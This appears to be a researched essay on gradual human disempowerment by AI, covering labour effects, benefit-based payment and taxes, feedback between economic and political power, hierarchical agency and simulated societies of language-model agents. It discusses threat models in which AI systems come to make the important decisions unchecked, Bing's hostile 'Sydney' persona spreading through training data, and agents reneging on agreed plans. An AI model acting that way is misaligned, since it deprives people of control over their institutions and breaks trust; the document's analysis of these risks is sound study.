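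Remote work is a rival explanation. Most jobs that AI can do are done on a computer, and people can do most of those from home. A beginner is harder to train when her colleagues are at home, so an employer with remote staff may prefer to hire someone experienced. That could produce the same gap even if AI had no effect.

To separate the effects of AI and remote work, researchers could compare jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do. Remote work would be the better explanation if young people's employment fell just as much in the jobs that AI does badly, and AI would be if it fell mainly in the jobs that AI does well. There may be too few remote-friendly jobs that AI does badly for a precise answer. Both causes could also contribute, since a beginner who gets little help from colleagues is easier to replace with AI.

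A gap in employment also doesn't show that AI makes beginners less productive. In a customer support study that Kallel and El Louadi cite, AI helped the least experienced workers most. An employer might respond by hiring more beginners or by serving the same customers with fewer people, as with the surveyors.

Whatever the cause, a lasting gap would affect more than the people who miss out on a first job. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a model by Ide in which firms automate entry-level tasks and growth later slows, because beginners no longer pick up experts' unwritten knowledge. A firm that hires no junior staff this year saves money, but in ten years it may have nobody who can supervise the AI.

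### Paying for benefit instead of use

Developers would have more reason to build AI that helps people if they earned more when it did. Edelman and colleagues propose AI market intermediaries that would arrange this for large groups of consumers. The intermediaries would replace flat subscriptions with payments based on how much the consumers benefit, as judged by the consumers' own values.

Suppose two companies sell AI companions. One is engaging and keeps 95 per cent of its users, while the other is more helpful but keeps only 85 per cent, partly because some users solve their problems and leave. An intermediary offers both companies $4 for each remaining user, plus $8 times a benefit score between 0 and 1:

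| | Engaging product | Helpful product |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stay | 95% | 85% |
| Income per initial user from a $10 subscription | $9.50 | $8.50 |
| Benefit score | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Contract payment per remaining user | $6.40 | $10.40 |
| Contract income per initial user | $6.08 | $8.84 |

With subscriptions, the engaging product earns a dollar more per initial user. Under the contract, the helpful one earns $2.76 more.

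However, the engaging company can refuse to sign and keep earning $9.50 from subscriptions unless the intermediary takes away enough of its customers, which would be hard if they like the product.

The intermediary also has to cover its costs. It pays the helpful company $10.40 per remaining user, so if each user pays it $10, it loses 40 cents per user even before the cost of measuring benefit. At $11 it keeps 60 cents per user, so if measuring benefit costs $600,000 a month, it needs a million paying users to break even. *Market Design for AI* (2026) includes similar constraints in a formal model of an intermediary that pays human creators and sells their work to an AI firm. In the model, the intermediary has a fixed running cost, and neither side will take part if it would do better without the deal. A charity or government could cover the early losses, but a government that did so would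 gain some say over what counts as a benefit.

The score is the weakest part of the scheme. If the engaging company signs and inflates its score from 0.3 to 0.8, it earns $9.88 and wins again, though a score of 0.67 would be enough. If the score comes from user ratings, inflating it might be easy, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment.

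An auditor could get a better measure by giving the product to a random half of the people on a waiting list and comparing the two halves some months later. The provider should neither choose nor pay the auditor. Penalties would help too, but if audits caught only one inflated score in ten, the engaging company's penalty would have to exceed $38 per initial user, ten times what it gains.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) gives some idea of the value of good measurement. It uses work that AI agents had already produced to simulate paying for the amount of AI use and paying for results. Paying for results roughly halved the amount of correct work delivered, from 38.3 to 19.4, but cut defective work from 61.3 to 2.9 and turned the firm's loss into a small profit. These results depended on the assumption that an inspection could estimate whether each piece of work was correct. Inspecting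 a program is also much easier than establishing whether an AI companion has improved someone's life.

Some AI providers already promote payment by results. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives the example of a recruitment agent that earns a fee for each candidate it screens and another for each successful hire. It warns that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only customers with enough market power will be able to negotiate such terms. An intermediary could give ordinary users that power by bargaining for them as a group.

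But payment by results rewards whatever the payer wants. The recruitment agent earns its fee by pleasing the employer, whether or not the job suits the person hired. A company could also pay an AI provider for every employee the AI replaces. Edelman and colleagues avoid this by having the intermediary represent the users. They list resistance to manipulation among the unsolved problems and report no trial of the scheme.

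### Taxes and bounded markets

A tax could apply even to companies that refuse to sign a contract. Edelman and colleagues suggest higher rates for "human-detached" activity, such as financial speculation in which one trader's gain is another's loss, and "human-antagonistic" activity, such as selling addictive products. In the example of the two companions, an 11 per cent tax on the engaging product's revenue would cut its income to $8.46 per initial user, just below the helpful product's $8.50.

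The tax office would face the same measurement problem as the intermediary, and more lobbying. It would also have to trace where products end up. A company that sells only to automated factories may still benefit people, for example if its parts go into ambulances. Two automated companies that trade only with each other could add one human customer to avoid the tax. A tax on all AI revenue would be easier to collect, but it would treat the ambulance parts and the addictive companion the same.

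Such a tax pays for itself, so it is easier to adopt than a subsidy. But a government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies would need its citizens' taxes less, like an oil state, and would lose money if the activity the tax was meant to discourage disappeared.

Governments could also confine some of the trade between AI agents to a separate market with its own currency and limits on what can pass in or out. For example, a city could give each resident's agent 100 credits a month to bid for delivery times, parking and quiet hours, and forbid companies from buying more. The fifty residents who lost their jobs and couldn't pay a firm to stop its noisy machine would then have something to bargain with. A daily limit on exchanges with the ordinary economy could keep a sudden crash in this market from spreading.

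The limits would be hard to enforce. A resident with no income would gladly sell 100 credits for £50, and a firm that bought credits from half the city would soon control the parking. The city could make credits non-transferable, but an agent could still bid as the firm wished in return for a payment outside the market. Auditors would have to watch the agents' dealings there too. Firms would join only if they couldn't get the parking any other way, so the idea is most practical for things a government already controls.

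### When AI can do the whole task

A worker who makes an AI system more productive keeps her job only if what she adds is worth more than her wage. Suppose the AI produces £100 of work a day alone and £150 with her. If she costs £80 a day, the employer makes £70 with her and £100 without her, ignoring the cost of the AI.

Human reviewers will probably add less as AI makes fewer mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Claude was wrong on 34.7 per cent of the questions, and people were right on 36.7 per cent of those. If an insurer's AI did as badly, and reviewing each of a million claims cost £10, people would correct about 127,000 errors at £79 each. If the AI was right 99 per cent of the time and people still caught the same share of its mistakes, they would correct only 3,670, at more than £2,700 each. It could make sense to pay that much to correct a decision on a claim for heart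 surgery, but not on one for a lost suitcase. These estimates leave out any correct decisions that reviewers would wrongly overrule.

New work could replace the work people lose to AI. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues cite economists who find that technology has often created tasks in which people had an advantage. This will continue only as long as people can do some of the new tasks better or more cheaply than AI. Benchmarks for human-AI teams can encourage developers to look for such tasks, but they can't guarantee that any exist.

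*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes the history of centaur chess, an early partnership between people and AI, as a transition between different kinds of complementarity rather than as a simple success or failure. Chess programs have long been far stronger than any person, yet people still earn a living from tournaments because audiences want to watch people play. The same preference may protect the incomes of some nurses, teachers and musicians for as long as their customers have money to spend, but it gives them much less leverage than workers have when an economy can't run without them.

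## Aligning interacting systems as a whole

Suppose a bookkeeper earns £30,000 a year and pays £6,000 of it in tax. AI replaces her, and the government pays her £24,000 a year from a tax on AI companies, so she has as much to spend as before. But the government used to lose £6,000 a year if she stopped working, and now it saves £24,000 a year if it stops paying her.

Kulveit and colleagues describe redistribution as shifting the burden of alignment from the economy to the state. Redistribution keeps the economy working for people only as long as the state continues it, and the state no longer needs their taxes, which were one source of its implicit alignment with them. The state also gains power over everyone who lives on its payments.

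Other remedies can also shift the burden, succeeding in one institution while leaving people less protected overall. The state could protect people from manipulative AI companions and propaganda, but an agency that can remove harmful messages can also remove criticism of the government. Voters could control the state more tightly through frequent referendums, but then anyone who can sway public opinion for a week can change the law.

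*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early would help, but a later government could keep the tax and cut the payments it funds. Requiring a two-thirds majority for any cut would make this harder. The safety of such a scheme depends on who could stop the payments and what they would lose by doing so.

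### When losses feed each other

A company that gains economic power can lobby for laws that earn it more money, which pays for more lobbying. A simple invented model shows how much this kind of feedback could matter.

Suppose people start with 100 points of influence in the economy and 100 in politics. Automation directly removes 10 points in the economy. Each point lost in either system then removes 0.6 points from the other, a number called the coupling. The first 10 points cost people 6 in politics, which costs them another 3.6 in the economy, then 2.16 in politics, and so on. The final losses satisfy two equations:

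economic loss = 10 + 0.6 × political loss

political loss = 0.6 × economic loss

The solution is a loss of about 15.6 points in the economy and 9.4 in politics. The result depends heavily on the coupling:

| Coupling | Economic loss | Political loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| 0.9 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 1 or more | no finite equilibrium | no finite equilibrium |

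At a coupling of 1, an initial loss of 10 points of influence in the economy causes a loss of 10 in politics, which causes another loss of 10 in the economy, and this continues until people have no influence left.

Adding culture makes the model much less stable. If each point lost in the economy, politics or culture removes 0.6 points from both of the others, every round of losses is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so the losses keep growing. With three systems, total losses level off only if the coupling is below 0.5, compared with 1 for two systems. A coupling between 0.5 and 1 could therefore look safe in a study of only the economy and politics but be unstable once culture is included.

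Breaking a single link between systems greatly reduces how much influence people lose. In the two-system model, if political losses no longer affect the economy, people lose 10 points in the economy and 6 in politics.

The coupling could also be negative. People who lose influence at work might organise in response and gain political influence. If each point lost in the economy adds 0.3 points in politics, and each point gained in politics restores 0.6 in the economy, an initial economic loss of 10 points shrinks to about 8.5. Kulveit and colleagues don't rule this out. They claim that the links between systems have no built-in tendency to favour people, so the direction has to be measured.

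### Estimating the coupling

Researchers could compare two similar regions, one of which lost a large employer to automation for reasons unrelated to politics. If workers' share of income fell by 10 points more in that region, and the policies its residents wanted then won 6 points less often, the effect of the economy on politics would be 0.6 points for each point of income share lost. Estimating the reverse effect would require a political change that the economy didn't cause, such as a court ruling on lobbying, and data on wages in the following years.

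Income share and political success are measured in different units, but researchers don't need to agree on a scale to answer the most important question, which is whether losses settle. With two systems, losses settle if the product of the two effects is below 1, and changing the scale doesn't change that product. If researchers measured political influence on a scale of 50 instead of 100, the effect of income share on political influence would halve to 0.3 and the reverse effect would double to 1.2, but their product would still be 0.36.

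Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI takes part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying and financial regulation. Together with the indicators for each institution, this would supply some of the missing data. Raymond D proposes studying earlier shifts of power, including the Meiji Restoration in Japan, the East India Company's rule in India and the decline of the British aristocracy.

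Estimates based on past data could easily understate how far losses in one system spread to others, though. In every historical case, the winners still needed large numbers of people to work and fight for them, which probably limited this spread.

### The policy-myopia account

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a more specific feedback loop. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower problems, as when a council buys rescue boats after every flood and never repairs the drains. The paper is about a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, and its causal chain runs as follows:

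1. AI systems that select information for attention make dramatic events look more urgent than slow, serious problems.
2. Institutions move money and experts from prevention to crisis response.
3. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive in a crisis, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI.
4. People get less practice at making and questioning decisions, so they become worse at both, which leads to more delegation.
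5. The AI systems keep pursuing the values they started with, and nobody is able to revise them.

At the end of the chain, people still vote and parliaments still pass budgets, but AI systems make the important decisions. Sahoo calls this the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment and says it becomes irreversible.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the chain is weak. Most of it comes from a mathematical model of people's capacity to contest AI decisions:

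next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × delegation − 0.09 if people don't use it)

With full delegation (1 on a scale from 0 to 1) and no practice, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year. It drops to half its original level after about four years and to 5 per cent after 16, so the date of "irreversibility" depends on the threshold chosen.

The larger problem is that the equation has no term that increases capacity. Sahoo tries three sets of rates, finds that capacity reaches the threshold after 8 to 50 years, and treats the shared outcome as a sign of robustness. But an equation with only losses produces a decline at any positive rate. If an institution's training programme added 5 points a year, on a scale where the original capacity is 100, capacity would settle at about 29 instead of approaching zero. Sahoo also reports that a full package of reforms leads to recovery,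 which the equation as written can't produce.

The historical evidence is a study of the US federal budget. By Sahoo's classification, spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. At those percentages, the total budget would be about $175 billion. The real one is several trillion, so the percentages must refer to something much smaller. Even a real fall in prevention spending would show only that governments neglect prevention after a crisis. AGI did not allocate any of this money, and a smaller budget doesn't show that officials became worse at making decisions.

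Sahoo criticises other proposals for treating public outrage as an outside force, when companies and politicians can manufacture it. He acknowledges that his own model also treats it this way.

There is better evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that doctors who had used AI to examine patients' bowels for 12 weeks detected 21 per cent fewer precancerous growths once it was taken away. This decline is much faster than Sahoo's 17 per cent a year, though finding growths is a narrower skill than contesting government decisions.

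*The enrichment paradox* also models delegation mathematically, but its predictions are quite different. In its model, people stay capable until AI reaches a critical level of ability, about 0.85 on the model's scale, and then quickly become dependent. Occasional AI failures help by forcing people to practise. Researchers could compare the two accounts by following similar offices that use AI systems of different quality. Sahoo's model predicts some loss of skill wherever people delegate, while the other predicts little loss below the threshold and a great deal above it.

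Neither model shows that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who delegate a lot may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For the loss to be permanent, people would have to lose all three, and evidence that they have lost a skill isn't evidence that they have lost any of these.

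### Agents made of agents

System-wide alignment is hard to define because people and institutions shape each other. Voters fund schools, for example, and schools teach children what to expect from a government. If an automated state taught its citizens to want only what it already provided, nearly everyone would report being satisfied. Under the simplest definition of alignment, producing what people want, the state would count as highly aligned even though it had shaped those wants itself.

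Giving individuals more power over institutions is therefore not a complete answer. Raymond D notes that healthy democracies depend on citizens who want constitutions and law enforcement, and that people sometimes vote against their own long-term interests. He describes the goal as a "friendly Leviathan", a civilisation that is neither too strong nor absent. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.)

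In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit proposes treating both a group and its members as agents. A company has goals and plans, and so do its employees. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he counts a group as an agent if this helps to predict what it will do. Treating the shoppers in a mall as one agent doesn't help, but a company that cuts its prices whenever a rival does is easier to predict as one agent than as 10,000 employees.

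Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that meets three conditions. It should describe agents at every level with the same kind of object, so that a ministry can be both a part of a state and a whole made of officials. It should represent goals and beliefs. And it should cover realistic situations such as conflicts between levels, including cases where the whole gains power at the expense of its parts. Standard models of voting don't meet the first condition, because the voters are agents but the result is only a decision. He would eventually like the theory to express what it means for an institution to be kind to its members.

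For system-wide alignment, such a theory would also have to define how much influence members have over the whole, distinguish education from manipulation when an institution changes what they want, and make predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose a farmers' cooperative hands its purchasing to AI agents, then its pricing, then its investments. The theory should predict after which step the cooperative will stop responding when its members change their minds. Raymond D suggests also testing whether the theory can explain why the US Constitution has not led to a centralisation of power.

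*A Phylogeny of Agents* notes that a firm run entirely by AI systems can count as aligned under one model of agency and misaligned under another. For example, the firm might look aligned as a market, because every trade inside it benefits both sides, but misaligned as a single agent if its overall effect is to buy up a town's water.

### Formal progress

The mathematics is at an early stage. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 10 people work full time in this area.

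*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) develops a formal test of when a group counts as one agent. The test compares a detailed model of every member with a simpler one in which the group is a single agent. If changes to the members have the same effects in both models, the simpler one is a valid description.

They tried an approximate version on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and the citizens differed in how much they gained from pollution and how much they suffered from the world total. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested how well they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. For comparison, they used a baseline that always predicted the old levels:

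| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, people state how much each outcome is worth to them and pay the cost their vote imposes on others. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for everybody, so the country has no consistent goals to discover.

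This is progress on deciding when a group is an agent, but it does little to show whether the group serves its members. A country with a permanent dictator would be very easy to model as a single agent. The researchers also chose simple assumptions over realistic ones and describe their example as a proof of concept.

Another theorem in the paper could help people keep a group of AI systems from becoming an agent with goals of its own. Roughly, if each part's policy stays fixed whatever policies the other parts adopt, the whole can't be an agent in any interesting sense. Real organisations rarely meet this condition, since employees constantly adapt to each other.

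Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every member gains from joining a larger agent. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and assume that it prefers the outcomes it considers more likely. They combine several agents by multiplying the members' probabilities for each outcome, weighted by each member's importance, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

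Suppose two members both give outcome A 90 per cent. One gives B 7 per cent and C 3 per cent, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the combined agent gives A about 90.8 per cent and B and C about 4.6 per cent each. Both members gain slightly by their own standards, because they agree on A and the combination makes their disagreement matter less. Lee and colleagues prove that such a shared gain is impossible with only two outcomes. It is also impossible if the group simply averages its members' probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide.

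The theorem doesn't apply directly to a referendum with two options. Its measure of welfare is designed for neural networks, which developers train to give high probability to the right text, whereas a person can think a war is likely without wanting one.

### Societies of language models

Simulations could test such theories much faster than history can. Raymond D is interested in whether ideas spread through groups of AI agents, what kinds of ideas survive, and whether the agents can escape from stable but bad situations.

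*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) is one attempt to add institutions to a simulated society. Each of five language-model agents gets 20 tokens per round, to keep or put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the agents. If everyone puts in everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens. If one agent keeps its tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, it ends with 45.6 and the others with 25.6, so each agent does best by contributing nothing.

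One of the five is a manager, who sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three from an agent, and each token spent on rewards gives an agent three. An agent that contributes nothing gains 13.6 tokens, and the manager must spend about 4.5 to cancel that gain, so the punishment budget is enough to deter two such agents but not three. The game also includes democratic governance and strategic communication between agents, so researchers can use it to study how these affect cooperation.

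Its measure of cooperation is a poor guide to how well the group does, because any contribution above zero counts as cooperation. If all five agents contribute one token each, the cooperation rate is 100 per cent, but each agent ends up with 20.6 tokens instead of 32.

*Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) is closer to the problem of shifted burdens, although its agents learn by trial and error and are not language models. Governments set taxes and compete for capital that can move between countries, households decide how much to work and spend, and firms and banks connect them. But each government is rewarded for improving social welfare, measured by GDP and inequality, so its incentive to look after households is built in. Testing whether a state neglects people it no longer needs would require rewarding governments for revenue or for staying in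 power instead, then gradually replacing the households' work with AI.

One cultural pattern has already spread by accident outside the laboratory, partly because AI systems reproduce it easily, though it did little harm. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so the personality entered the text that developers used to train later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can make even another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney.

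Results from simulated societies may not apply well to people. Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of this kind of game, so the models may repeat what people in the experiments did. A simulated worker can't quit or go hungry, and five copies of one model are much more alike than five colleagues. Researchers could test how well results transfer by changing a rule in both human and AI groups, such as halving the effect of a punishment, and checking whether both respond in the same direction and by a similar amount. Matching average scores would be weaker evidence, since a model could reproduce those from its training data.

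Institutions are harder still to simulate, because they change over decades and their members can rewrite the rules. A simulation of a housing cooperative should at least predict how real cooperatives changed after the model's training data ended.

The results may apply better to AI agents that deal with each other in real markets, since these are the same kind of system as those tested. In Yao and colleagues' resource-sharing games, for example, agents often abandoned plans they had just agreed on. A company that wants two such agents to manage a warehouse should take that seriously even if human pairs behave differently, but it would have to repeat the test with each new model.

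### One centre of power or many

Much of the pressure to replace people comes from competition, so a single authority that could regulate competition everywhere would remove a lot of that pressure.

Raymond D guesses that putting AI development in one nationalised laboratory would make misuse less likely and reduce racing between developers, which would lower the risk of misaligned AI. But he also expects it to make a coup more likely, leave the rest of society less prepared for AI, and weaken citizens relative to the state. His guesses illustrate how a policy that reduces one AI risk can increase another.

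Competition between states has also helped people in the past. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for taxes, work and military service. If AI does the work and the fighting, the same competition would reward states for spending less on people. So the history of competing states may be a poor guide to whether dispersed power would protect people now.

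A calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose any government has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling permanently under the control of a group that ignores its citizens:

| Event within 50 years | Probability |
|---|---|
| A single world government falls | 39% |
| At least one of ten independent governments falls | 99% |
| All ten fall | about 0.01% |

Ten governments are far safer than one if free countries can survive next to a captured one, but more dangerous if a captured country can use unrestrained AI to outgrow or conquer the rest, because a single failure may then cause the others to fail. The calculation also assumes that governments fail independently. If all ten run on the same company's AI, one flaw or hidden instruction could cause them all to fail.

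A central authority wouldn't end competition. Officials would still compete for promotion by flattering their superiors, building coalitions and buying votes. Raymond D also warns that technology can make people act self-destructively even when nobody gains a competitive advantage, so competition isn't the whole problem. For example, a world government that stopped firms from racing could still have citizens who spent their lives with addictive AI companions.

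Power can also be divided between the economy, politics and culture instead of between countries. Sahoo proposes firewalls, such as limits on money flowing between these systems, restrictions on companies' political speech, and cultural institutions independent of both business and the state. In the feedback model, these firewalls correspond to weaker coupling between the systems. They would also block some useful influence, since governments need to regulate companies and voters need to hear from companies.

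Someone would have to enforce the firewalls, and a body strong enough to do so everywhere would be worth capturing. Countries could instead give the body a narrow job, such as inspecting how companies use AI in election campaigns, and no army or courts. It would then be much less dangerous if captured, but a powerful government could ignore it.
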